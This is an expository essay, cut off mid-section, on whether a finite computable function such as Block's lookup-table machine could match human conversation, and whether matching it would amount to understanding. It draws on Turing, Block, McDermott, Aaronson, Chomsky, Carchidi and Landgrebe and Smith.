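# Whether a Finite Computable Function Can Capture Language Use, or Understanding Requires Causal Contact with the World

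## Functions, machines and what counts as understanding a language

Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether a machine could use a language as people do, and whether a machine that did so would understand it. Part of the dispute is mathematical. If conversations have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, and in principle a very long list could pair every possible beginning of a conversation with a sensible reply. Such a list is a finite function, and every finite function is computable, which means that some step-by-step procedure produces its outputs.

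The rest of the dispute is about meaning. One view, here called behavioural sufficiency, is that being able to respond sensibly to whatever people say is enough for understanding. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle reject that view. Another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, argued that words refer to things only if the right kind of causal connection links the users of the words to those things. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny even the mathematical part, since they think no computable model can reproduce human dialogue. These writers are often answering different questions, which is hard to see without some vocabulary from computer science and the study of meaning.

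### Functions, procedures and physical systems

A function pairs each input with an output. It doesn't need a formula, though school algebra leaves many people thinking it does. In *Digital Logic Design*, Even and Medina treat a function as a list of pairs. For example, addition of the whole numbers below 100 pairs 47 and 38 with 85, and it has an output for each of the other 9,999 pairs of numbers.

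A person can add 47 and 38 by looking the pair up in a table of 10,000 sums, or by using the method children learn at school. In the school method, they add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. Both procedures compute the same function. Carrying also relies on a table, but only of the hundred sums of single digits. The textbook chapter *Computation and Representation* (2019) gives a similar pair of programs for multiplication. To multiply 12 by 7, one program adds 12 seven times and the other works digit by digit. Both print 84, but the first becomes far slower as the numbers grow.

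A procedure also needs something to carry it out. That can be a computer, a person following instructions or, in the same chapter's words, "the evolution of some natural system". In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels, the function, the procedure and what carries it out, using a cash register as his example. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes the top level as the theory of addition, the middle as the routine of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the bottom as wires and transistors.

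So we can know which function a speaker's replies fit and still know nothing about how the speaker produces them or what the speaker is made of.

### Machines with and without a tape

The simplest general model of a computing machine is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. As Fitch and Friederici (2012) explain in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, the automaton begins in a start state and moves between states, with each move depending only on the present state and the present input symbol. For example, an automaton needs only two states to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. "Finite" refers to the number of states, and the input string can be as long as one likes.

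A finite automaton still cannot recognize some simple patterns. Fitch and Friederici's example is the set of strings in which a run of As precedes an equally long run of Bs, such as AB, AABB and AAABBB. Suppose an automaton with *k* states could accept exactly these strings. If it reads every run of 1 to *k* + 1 As, beginning each time from its starting state, there are more runs than states, so two runs of different lengths, *i* and *j*, must leave it in the same state. It will then respond identically to whatever follows. If it accepts *i* As followed by *i* Bs, it will also wrongly accept *j* As followed by *i* Bs. An automaton with more states makes the same mistake on longer strings.

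A Turing machine is a finite automaton with a tape, a strip of squares of unlimited length on which it can read, write and erase symbols. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who devised it in 1936, was thinking of a human clerk doing sums, with a limited number of states of mind and as much scratch paper as the job requires. *Loops and infinity*, a later chapter of the same textbook, opens its account of his machines with a passage in which he wrote that "computing is normally done by writing certain symbols on paper". At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. Its rules then use that symbol and the machine's current state to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For the As and Bs, the machine can store a count of the As on its tape and compare it with the number of Bs.

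The entry *Turing Machines* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that adds. It represents a number *n* as *n* + 1 strokes, so 3 is four strokes and 4 is five, with a gap between them. The machine erases the first stroke, moves right and fills the gap with a new stroke. It then moves back to the left end, erases one more stroke and stops, leaving eight strokes, which stand for 7. The same six rules add any two whole numbers. A printed table covering every pair of numbers of up to forty digits would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

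The rules themselves form a finite function small enough to print on a card. Six lines of rules can cover infinitely many sums because the machine applies them repeatedly and has somewhere to store its intermediate results.

Computer scientists call a function computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input. Most of them also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can compute. The definition of computable allows unlimited tape and time, and according to the Stanford entry, some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. An actual computer has a fixed amount of storage, so it is not strictly a Turing machine. On this point Stabler (2012), in *Patterns and factors in natural systems*, cites a 1979 textbook by Hopcroft and Ullman that treats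 the computer itself as a finite-state system.

### Why "finite" and "computable" raise different questions

The proof that every finite function is computable is short. All the function's inputs and outputs can be written in a list, so a machine can compute the function by finding the input in the list and returning the output beside it. The lecture notes in the University of Washington's *Computational models* contain a tidier version, in which the machine reads an input of *n* binary digits one at a time and takes a different branch for each 0 or 1. Each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs leads to its own end point, where the answer is written. This machine needs no tape. A tape can save an enormous amount of space, but it doesn't make any more finite functions computable.

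The proof establishes only that a correct list exists, not that anyone could draw it up. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. But only finitely many machines have rules that fit on one typed page, and each either prints the symbol at some point or never does. Some finite list of yeses and noes is therefore correct, so the function for these machines is computable, even though Turing's proof rules out a general method for compiling such a list for every page size. The University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits* gives the same result for electronic circuits. For any yes-or-no problem, even one that no procedure solves in general, a suitable circuit exists for each fixed length of input.

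Every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, so the question of computability arises only for functions with infinitely many. Addition over the whole numbers and Turing's printing problem both have infinitely many possible inputs, but only addition is computable. Anyone who says that human conversation is uncomputable must therefore either mean conversations with no upper limit on their length or deny that a function describes conversation at all.

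### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator puts written questions to an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to decide which is the person. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator and the person tries to help. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes. He was wrong about the date, since the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this kind, were nowhere near that standard at the end of the century. The five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of the prediction, and one can change both without giving up the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether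 a machine can do this well from the conceptual question of what to conclude if it does. Turing himself claimed only that success would be good grounds for crediting the machine with intelligence, and that failure would prove nothing, because an intelligent being might be bad at conversation or might refuse to lie about being a machine. In his best-known objection, Block describes a machine that would pass by looking up every reply in a stored table.

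Five minutes of questions could not establish the thesis of behavioural sufficiency, because it concerns a capacity to respond to whatever might come up, and a test only samples that capacity.

### Two ways of knowing what a word means

Understanding a language involves semantic competence, the grasp of what words and sentences mean. In *The neural substrates of inferential and referential semantic processing*, Marconi, Manenti and colleagues (2012) divide a speaker's competence with words into two abilities. Inferential competence relates words to other words. A speaker uses it to recognize that cats are animals, or to infer "Rome is south of Milan" from "Milan is north of Rome". Referential competence relates words to things. A speaker uses it to tell cats from cows, or to hand over a hammer rather than pliers when asked for a hammer.

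For most everyday words, most people know about the thing the word refers to and can also recognise it, but they aren't always equally good at both. Marconi and colleagues imagine a bookish scientist who knows everything about a rare tropical flower but has trouble recognising it because they have never seen one in nature. Someone else may be very good at picking out primroses but know almost nothing about them.

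Brain damage can greatly widen the gap between the two abilities. A patient known as JB, whom Riddoch and Humphreys described in 1987, made no errors when he matched words to definitions or to related words, but he named 45.5 per cent of things correctly by sight. He could still match a word to its picture, perfectly if the alternatives looked quite different and 70 per cent of the time if they resembled the target. He had therefore lost a good part of his referential competence, but far from all of it. The opposite pattern is rarer. One patient with Alzheimer's disease named every picture correctly and did almost as well at matching words to pictures, but scored 79 and 67 per cent on two tests of finding the word for a definition. Healthy people scored at least 98 and 87 per cent on those tests.

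Such cases are good evidence that one ability can survive damage to the other. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could acquire one without the other, because these patients learned to talk before they fell ill, with working eyes and hands. Patients like JB may also have kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to reach it from vision, a possibility that Marconi and colleagues allow. Their brain scans of people doing both kinds of task suggest that the two abilities are partly separate in the brain. All the tasks engaged a large shared network, but the inferential ones also engaged areas of the left temporal lobe, and the referential ones the right fusiform gyrus.

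Referential competence belongs to a speaker and differs from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. When the bookish scientist writes about the flower, the name refers to that flower even if the scientist could not find one in a forest. Putnam went further and held that no speaker in a community may be able to identify what a word refers to.

### Four questions

Arguments about machines and language tend to run together four questions:

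1. Does some function match the way people use language?
2. Is that function computable?
3. Does matching it suffice for understanding?
4. Does understanding require causal links to the world as well?

Suppose a night porter in a Lisbon hotel speaks no Finnish but has a card listing the thirty questions that Finnish guests most often write down at the desk, with a good answer beside each. When a guest hands him one of these questions, he finds it on the card and copies out the answer. His colleague on the day shift grew up in Helsinki and answers the same thirty questions in exactly the same words. For those questions, one function describes them both, and it is computable because it is finite, but only his colleague understands the questions.

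The porter's case shows that a function can match someone's replies perfectly over some range, whether or not that person understands them. It doesn't refute behavioural sufficiency, because that thesis is about the capacity to deal with anything a guest might ask, and a thirty-first question would expose the porter's lack of understanding. If the card covered every possible conversation, there would be no such question, and people's intuitions about that case differ. Some think that anything able to answer every question must understand, even if the thing that understands is the porter and card together. Others think that making the card longer doesn't produce understanding.

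Whether human language use is computable also doesn't settle whether matching it amounts to understanding. If people's language use followed an uncomputable function, no Turing machine could match it in full, but the question about understanding would be just as open.

Anyone who holds that matching suffices for understanding cannot also require causal links, unless nothing could match without them. Someone who denies that matching suffices may still accept or reject that requirement. For example, one can share Block's objection to the processing inside the table machine and still think contact with the world is irrelevant. The porter already has contact with the world, since he handles keys, luggage and breakfast trays every night. If he lacks understanding because causal links are missing, they have to be links between those things and the Finnish words on the card.

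## How a conversation of limited length fits in a finite table

The porter's card has thirty entries. A card with an entry for every conversation that anyone could have in an hour would be unimaginably larger, but it would still be finite. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The speakers choose from a finite stock of symbols.
2. The conversation has a maximum length.
3. The input for each reply is the whole conversation history.
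4. Every history has at least one sensible reply.

A keyboard with 95 characters allows 95 remarks of one character, 95 × 95 of two characters, and so on up to the length limit. There are therefore only finitely many possible conversation histories. The table lists each history with a sensible reply beside it. This defines a finite function, so it is computable.

The premise about sensible replies is weaker than it may seem. "Sorry, you've lost me" is a sensible reply to gibberish, and silence often is too. The table can leave out histories in which the machine has already talked nonsense, since a machine that follows the table never reaches them. "Sensible" doesn't need an exact definition either, as long as each remaining history has one reply that is clearly all right.

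### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a large and clever team compiling such a list. The team starts with every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keeps those in which at least one party makes sense throughout. Block calls these sensible strings. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say if she were sat at a teletype and asked silly questions.

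When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that searches a tree. Each possible opening remark is a branch, for which the team writes just one reply, and each reply leads to new branches for everything the interrogator might say next. The machine follows the branches that match the interrogator's remarks. Conversations that begin the same way share one path through the start of the tree, whereas the list repeats their shared opening in every string.

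Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had the basic idea in 1956, 25 years before Block. They imagined a machine that looks up the right response in a "dictionary" for any given input, "including past history". Jack Copeland quotes them in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) tries to fill some gaps in Block's description. He points out that the strings need a marker between turns, because otherwise "Yes. Why?" could be either a single remark or a "Yes" from one party and a "Why?" from the other. The replies also need timing. Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both equally fast would be easy to spot. McDermott therefore stores a list of times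 with each reply, in milliseconds, one for each character. He also limits each of the interrogator's remarks to 500 characters. The one-hour limit already keeps the number of remarks finite, because nobody types infinitely fast, but the character limit makes them easier to count.

### Counting the entries

Suppose an interrogator can say only "Yes", "No" or "Why?" and speaks four times. There are 3 possible histories when the machine makes its first reply, 9 at its second, 27 at its third and 81 at its fourth, so the table needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 entries.

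This count leaves out the machine's replies. McDermott explains that this works if the table has just one reply to each history, because the interrogator's remarks then determine the machine's replies. If the machine could also say three different things at each turn, and the table needed a line for every combination, the histories would be 1, 3, 5 and 7 remarks long. The table would then need 3 + 27 + 243 + 2,187 = 2,460 lines.

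Block estimates how many strings of sentences could make up an hour's conversation, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are around 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words. A speaker with 32 words to choose from at each point in the sentence could produce about that many. Many of these sentences would be grammatical but meaningless, so Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them mean something. He allows 100 sentences for the hour, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> strings.

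Block's estimate is too high for a tree with one reply to each remark, because it counts every series of 100 meaningful sentences, including all those in which the replies have nothing to do with the questions. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, such a tree has only about (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>750</sup> complete paths. But the estimate is also too low in one respect, because interrogators make typing errors, invent words and talk nonsense, and it leaves such remarks out.

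McDermott counts characters instead. There are about 7.3 × 10<sup>988</sup> possible remarks of 500 characters if each character is one of 95. He reduces this to roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>367</sup> by limiting the interrogator mostly to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for punctuation and made-up names. Fifty exchanges then give (10<sup>367</sup>)<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>18,350</sup> paths. McDermott's own figure is 10<sup>17,500</sup>, which seems to be a slip. No such table would fit in the observable universe, but the finiteness argument works equally well with any of these numbers.

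### Why the table needs the whole history

A table with one entry for each possible last remark would be far smaller, with 3 entries instead of 120 in the example with three remarks. But it would give the same answer every time someone asked "Why?", whatever they were asking about. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér, 2015) gives the example "Do you remember what my first question was?" No single reply to that is right in every conversation, so the table needs a separate entry for each way the conversation could have begun.

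McDermott imagines an interrogator who says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. His branch of the tree must have "Pradeep" wherever the name comes up later, and the tree needs almost identical branches for Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer would store the name and use one branch for all of them. That program would compute the same function with less storage, but it would not be a pure lookup table, because it would work out part of the reply.

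We can also treat the tree as a finite automaton with a different state for each history. The small example needs 121 states, one for each of the 120 histories and one to start from. The machine can answer a question about the first remark because different first remarks have left it in different states.

Gauvrit and colleagues also consider sentences built by nesting a phrase inside itself, such as "the meaning of the meaning of meaning". If people can get some meaning from such sentences at any length, no finite table can cover them all. But 500 characters can hold "meaning of" only about 45 times, so these sentences are a problem for the table only when the conversation has no maximum length.

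### Speakers who vary their answers

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, even when the conversation before it was the same. A function has exactly one output for each input, so it might seem that no function could describe their answers.

A person may have five good answers available, and the table contains one of them, which is enough if the aim is only to reply sensibly. McDermott compares the table to what game theorists call a pure strategy, a complete plan that fixes one move for every possible situation. The table's weakness is that two interrogators who type the same things will get exactly the same conversation, so McDermott has to assume that they don't compare notes.

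To copy how a particular person's replies vary, we need a function that outputs a list of possible replies with a probability for each. After "How are you?", for example, "Fine, thanks" might have a probability of 0.7 and "Tired" 0.3. If we round the probabilities to some number of decimal places, the function is still finite, and a machine could follow it by rolling a ten-sided die. The machine would then have to keep its own replies in the history, because the interrogator's remarks would no longer determine them.

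If we make the rolls part of the input, each input again has one output. In the small example, three remarks and ten possible rolls make 30 combinations at each turn, so the table would have 30 + 900 + 27,000 + 810,000 = 837,930 entries.

Block admits he has shown only that his machine could respond sensibly, not that it could duplicate a real person's responses. He adds that it would make no essential difference if the programmers used a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

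### Is interaction more than a function?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that functions cannot describe interaction. A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape before it starts, whereas what people say next in a conversation depends on what they have just heard. In *Interactive foundations of computing*, Wegner wrote that interaction is "not expressible by a finite initial input string". He also objected that functions leave out time. He concluded that machines that exchange messages with their surroundings are more powerful than Turing machines, even if they only repeat each message they receive.

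Wegner is right that no function can take the interrogator's opening remark and return the rest of the conversation, because that remark doesn't settle what the interrogator will say later. But the table pairs each history with only the next reply, and the machine consults it again at every turn. The interrogator can react freely to each reply, since the table has an entry for anything they might type. Wegner's repeating machine works the same way, since its reply to any history is the last remark in it.

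The table can also include time. McDermott's replies already come with their timing. The interrogator's timing is harder to handle, because an interrogator could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. McDermott avoids this problem by having each remark reach the machine all at once. We could instead add the millisecond of every keystroke to the history. An hour has 3.6 million milliseconds, so a 500-character remark has an enormous but finite number of possible timings, at most 3.6 million to the power of 500, or about 10<sup>3,278</sup>.

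Wegner's stronger claims depend on interactions that never have to end. Even an infinite list couldn't contain every possible endless stream of messages. In *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) criticize a later paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach for this reliance on the infinite. They say that many of its claims require going through infinite domains without limit, and that describing such a process doesn't mean any machine can carry it out. To convince them, someone would have to show that a new kind of machine can solve a problem that Turing machines can't, and that such a machine could physically be built.

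Other computer scientists have extended Turing's theory to cover interaction. ERCIM News' *When Turing Meets Milner*, for example, proposes a notion of an executable process alongside that of a computable function. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, survey several such models. One of these models goes beyond the ordinary Turing machine, but only because it lets in outside information that no Turing machine could compute. They also complain that the literature focuses on whether interactive machines reduce to Turing machines and neglects the mechanisms that make interaction possible. That complaint also applies to the table, which has a reply for every history but doesn't explain how a remark gets into the machine or how a reply comes out at the right moment.

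### News, eyes and limbs

Block's machine also has no information about events after its table was finished, so it can't comment on this morning's news. Block answers that intelligence doesn't require knowledge of current events. The programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years or, with much more work, keep reprogramming it. An interrogator can also tell the machine the news, which then becomes part of the conversation history.

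For any given day, some table has replies that fit that day's news, even though nobody could have identified it the day before. So the function exists despite the objection. But the objection does show that no single table of typed conversations can match a well-informed person's replies year after year, because people keep learning things that nobody has typed to them. To include those things, we would have to expand the history to cover everything the person sees, hears and feels.

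Block argues that even this larger history would be finite. He imagines covering a person's sense organs with a surface that rounds off every stimulus, so that a value of 0.111… becomes 0.11. He says that fine enough rounding would not change what the person thinks or does. Only finitely many series of rounded stimuli are possible in a finite time. The same is true of movements, so programmers could in principle list what a robot should do in every situation.

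Rounding must make a difference for some stimuli. If someone says "yes" when a light is bright enough and "no" when it is dimmer, rounding a brightness right beside the borderline may change the answer. That hardly matters if we only want sensible behaviour, since either answer is acceptable near the borderline.

Block prefers a different argument. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. If they were otherwise very like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. A picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, so there are finitely many films of any given length. An intelligent being could therefore have a finite range of stimuli.

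McDermott doubts that anyone has described the robot's table clearly enough. Whoever builds it would have to decide which stimuli are physically possible. They might need to allow for a jet passing overhead or an opponent's shots at ping-pong, and perhaps for every atom within a light-hour. If they instead included every mathematically possible series of stimuli, the table would still be finite, but nearly all of it would deal with meaningless noise, and it's not obvious what sensible behaviour would be in a world of noise. Typed conversation is easier, because "I don't understand" is nearly always an available reply.

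### The table as a reply to Penrose

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved and can't prove its own consistency. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose hold that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the rules are consistent, so no machine that follows fixed rules can simulate mathematicians.

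The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this argument to the Turing test. For any digital computer, there is some question it can't answer correctly. If the human intellect has no such limit, an interrogator could ask that question and identify the computer. Turing had already replied in 1950 that it wasn't clear people are free of such limits.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) gives a reply that works whatever people's limits are. He supposes that two people never exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table could then list every possible history *H* of their conversation, along with the action *f<sub>B</sub>*(*H*) that the second person, B, would take next. Because the table is finite, *f<sub>B</sub>* is computable, and even a finite automaton could compute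 it. Aaronson concludes that if anything fundamental stops computers from passing the Turing test, it does not lie in the theory of computability.

If B is a mathematician, the table includes B's opinion of every statement short enough to come up in the conversation. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that must handle infinitely many statements. Turing's printing problem likewise becomes computable if the machines' rules have to fit on one page.

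In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose accepts that such a computer might give the right output by luck. But he points out that other computers would contain lists of false theorems, or a mix of true and false ones, and we would need a way to tell which computer to trust. He adds that the odds against getting the right one by chance are enormous, and that the list doesn't explain how anyone decides which statements are true.

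In the small example, if the machine can give any of three replies at each of its 120 entries, there are 3<sup>120</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>57</sup>, possible tables.

Aaronson is right that Penrose has retreated. Lucas and Penrose had offered a test that people could pass and computers couldn't, but theorems about what Turing machines can compute are irrelevant if we have to look inside a computer to decide whether it really understands its answers. Penrose's question about trust is a good one, but it concerns how we could find the right program or justify relying on it, so it can't show that no such program exists. Aaronson suggests that Penrose would have a better case if he argued that any program able to pass the test would have to be impossibly large or slow. Penrose could also drop the limit on the conversation's length, since the table is finite only because of that limit.

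### Existence without a method

For any fixed limit on length, then, some computable function gives a sensible reply to every history. That would be true even if people's replies came from an immaterial soul, because a finite list can record replies from any source. The finiteness argument is therefore no evidence that the mind is a computer. Gauvrit and colleagues draw that conclusion too quickly when they title a section "The Turing test is trivial, ergo the mind is algorithmic". Their better argument is that a table would be far too large for a brain, so people must produce their replies in some more compact way.

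The argument also doesn't show that anyone could build the machine. Block claims only that it is logically possible, though he thinks the laws of nature might allow it too. A much smaller program with equally good replies could be just as hard to produce. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take an exponential amount of computing to find.

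The function's existence also doesn't settle whether a machine that used the table would understand the conversation. Block is sure it wouldn't, but he bases this on how the machine produces its replies, not on which function it computes.

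## Arguments that human dialogue is beyond any computable model

If a conversation has a maximum length, some finite table contains a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in it. Two arguments nevertheless conclude that no machine could talk as people do. René Descartes made the first in 1637, and the linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the twentieth century. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published the second in 2019 and expanded it into a book in 2022.

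"Machines can't do it" could mean any of three things:

1. No function matches the way people talk.
2. Some function matches it, but no computable function does.
3. Some computable function matches it, but nobody can find that function in practice.

If the aim is sensible replies and the conversation has a length limit, the table leaves open only whether anyone can find the function.

### Descartes's test and Chomsky's three properties

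Descartes held that the parts of things and the contact between them explain everything in nature except the mind. He asked how to tell a machine built to look like a person from a real one. He thought such a machine might utter words, and even particular words when something acted on its organs, but that it could never arrange its words in varied ways to suit whatever people said to it, "as men of the lowest grade of intellect can do". He took this ability as a sign of an immaterial mind.

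Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, gave a fuller version in 1668. He would accept that another body had a mind like his own if its signs did not depend on the body's state, agreed with his own signs, and gave him new ideas related to what he already had in mind.

Chomsky drew on these writings in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), where he described the "creative aspect of language use". The phrase refers to ordinary talk, not poetry in particular. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, sets out the three properties Chomsky took from these writings.

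The first argument is that language use is unbounded, because speakers can combine a finite vocabulary into an unlimited range of messages. This is a claim about what speakers are able to say, since in practice they also use many stock phrases.

Speech is also stimulus-free: things around a speaker may prompt a remark but don't determine what it will be. Someone watching the rain can say "It's raining", "I left the washing out", "My father used to sell umbrellas" or nothing at all. Chomsky had used this point in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as responses controlled by stimuli. If a man looks at a red chair and says "red" or "chair", Skinner can name the colour or the object as the stimulus, but only after hearing the word, so he hasn't predicted anything.

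Finally, speech is appropriate. It suits the circumstances, and other people find it coherent and might have said something similar themselves. In this account, "appropriate" can't mean caused by the circumstances, and it doesn't mean serving a definite goal.

Speech counts as creative only if it is appropriate, free of stimulus control, and unbounded. The recorded voice in a lift is appropriate because it names the right floor, but the floor controls what it says. Words drawn from a hat are free of any stimulus and can go on forever, but they are rarely appropriate. Carchidi says that creative speech is neither determined nor random, and that this is why Chomsky and many of his followers doubt that science can explain it.

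### Whether the three properties rule out a function

They do rule out a function whose only input is the immediate stimulus. A person at a window could make any of several remarks about the same rain, and a function can't give more than one output for the same input.

But the function can take a larger input. Block's table takes the whole conversation history, and one can add everything the speaker has seen and heard that day, or since birth. Whether this is enough depends on how strictly one reads "stimulus-free". If it means only that nothing in the speaker's immediate surroundings fixes the remark, a function of the whole history can easily qualify, since it can give different replies to the same rain when the histories differ.

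Chomsky seems to mean something stronger. According to *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 paper that defends the Cartesian view, he uses "stimulus-free" to mean "uncaused". If so, a speaker with the same past could have said something else. A function could still describe what the speaker did say, because a function only pairs inputs with outputs and doesn't need the inputs to cause them. Nobody's complete history happens twice, so a list of everything a person said, each remark paired with the history before it, never pairs one history with two different remarks. There may be no fact about what a free speaker would have said in conversations that never took place, but there are still things the speaker could appropriately have said, and a table of sensible replies needs only one of them for each history.

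Unboundedness doesn't make language use uncomputable either. If conversations can be of any length, no finite list can contain them all, but a finite set of rules can still cover infinitely many cases. A Turing machine with six rules, for example, can add any two whole numbers. Chomsky himself relies on this fact. He and other linguists learned from the theory of computation how a finite brain could produce infinitely many sentences, and he and a co-author have described the human capacity for language as a "neurobiological Turing machine". But he calls it a mystery how people choose what to say.

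A proof that no computable function matches human dialogue would have to show that no step-by-step procedure can pick an appropriate reply to every conversation history, however long. None of the three properties implies this. At most, they support pessimism about what scientists will be able to explain, and Carchidi notes that Chomsky considers even that failure likely, not certain. Even if scientists never explain how people choose their words, engineers might find a function that matches those choices without understanding why it works.

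### Carchidi's case against language models

Carchidi tests language models against each property. A model such as GPT-4 predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Given an input, it will produce a likely continuation. It won't stay silent or start a conversation unless someone has programmed it to, so Carchidi calls language models stimulus-controlled. Programmers can make a model sometimes output the second or third most likely token, but he doesn't count that as freedom, because the model is still bound to its input and instructions.

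He accepts that models are unbounded in a weak sense, since they produce new combinations of words. Being unbounded in the strong sense, which he thinks is the relevant one, means using language to think and to express thoughts. He doubts that models do this, partly because of evidence that they learn differently from people. For instance, small models can learn artificial languages with rules that no human language has, although less efficiently than natural ones.

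Companies train chatbots on people's judgements of their replies, to make the replies useful, ethical and legal. Carchidi calls the result "functional" appropriateness, because the replies serve a goal that somebody else set.

The 2026 paper extends the argument to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. Agents posted more than 120,000 times on Moltbook, a social network built for them, within days of its launch in January 2026, and some discussed founding a religion. But people had registered these agents and told them what to post about, and the software prompted them at intervals to take part. The paper likewise treats an OpenAI model's disproof of a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as an output that followed from an input, even though the disproof was new and correct.

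The word "stimulus" is a problem for this argument. The paper points out that, with a language model, we can identify the stimulus before we see the reply, which Skinner couldn't do with the man and the chair. But the arrival of an input lets us predict only that the model will reply. To predict what it will say, we need the entire conversation, any hidden instructions and the billions of numbers inside the model, and then we more or less have to run it. Chomsky complained that Skinner had stretched "stimulus" to include whatever was going on inside the speaker, and counting all of this as the stimulus stretches the word just as far. If we count only the latest remark, it doesn't control the reply, since models answer "Why?" differently depending on what came before.

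Language models are stimulus-free only in the sense that the immediate stimulus doesn't determine their replies. Those replies still have causes, but no conversation could show that people's remarks are uncaused.

Carchidi is willing to grant that GPT-4 and similar models pass the Turing test, but he denies that this amounts to passing Descartes's test, partly because the machine has no choice about taking part. His objection is about whether something that gives the right replies is really using language, not whether a machine can match human talk, so it doesn't support any of the three claims about functions. The 2026 paper also says that a scientific explanation of ordinary language use remains possible.

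### Language models as models of creative use

Other researchers think language models could help provide that explanation. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald wrote an article on what linguistics can learn from these models, and 25 commentaries appeared in response. One commentary argues that language models are the first workable scientific models of creative language use, because they produce new sentences that suit the situation and researchers can study the internal processes that produce them.

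The commentary suggests several mechanisms that might matter. A large model can represent millions of features of a text, so it can distinguish very similar situations. A mechanism called attention picks out the parts of the conversation that bear on the next word. The model produces its reply one token at a time, so it can build sentences that nobody has written before. Training on feedback makes the replies fit the speaker's purposes better. Earlier dialogue programs worked only in narrow areas, which the commentary attributes to how little they could represent.

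In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) count the commentary's proposal among the lines of research they find promising. They describe language models as the only systems apart from the human brain that show "normal language use". In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) similarly argues that competent use is what matters, giving the example of his five-year-old, who uses language very well but can't diagram a sentence's grammar.

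The disagreement with Carchidi is partly about definitions. The commentary takes stimulus-freedom to mean that speech goes beyond fixed associations between stimulus and response, which a mechanism can do. The commentary would not persuade someone who thinks human speech is uncaused, but it does weaken the case for calling creative use a mystery, because a working example shows at least one way a physical system can produce replies that are both new and appropriate. Similar replies alone can't show whether people produce them the same way.

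*Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023), whose title comes from Chomsky's account of Descartes, lists the three choices that remain once machines can imitate our use of language. We can insist that their language will always differ from ours in some vital respect, accept that they think as we do, or explain exactly why something that produces language might still lack thought. Descartes would have chosen the first, and Carchidi is attempting the third.

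### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, make a bolder claim about behaviour. Searle accepts that a machine might hold a convincing conversation and denies that it would understand. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could build the machine in the first place. Their main argument has four steps:

1. There can be no mathematical models of the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
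2. Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
3. Artificial general intelligence would have to be able to emulate human dialogue.
4. Therefore there can be no artificial general intelligence.

They give three reasons for the opening premise. Dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for applying any known type of mathematical model. It also varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough examples to train a machine. And people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine couldn't learn the right interpretations from the words alone.

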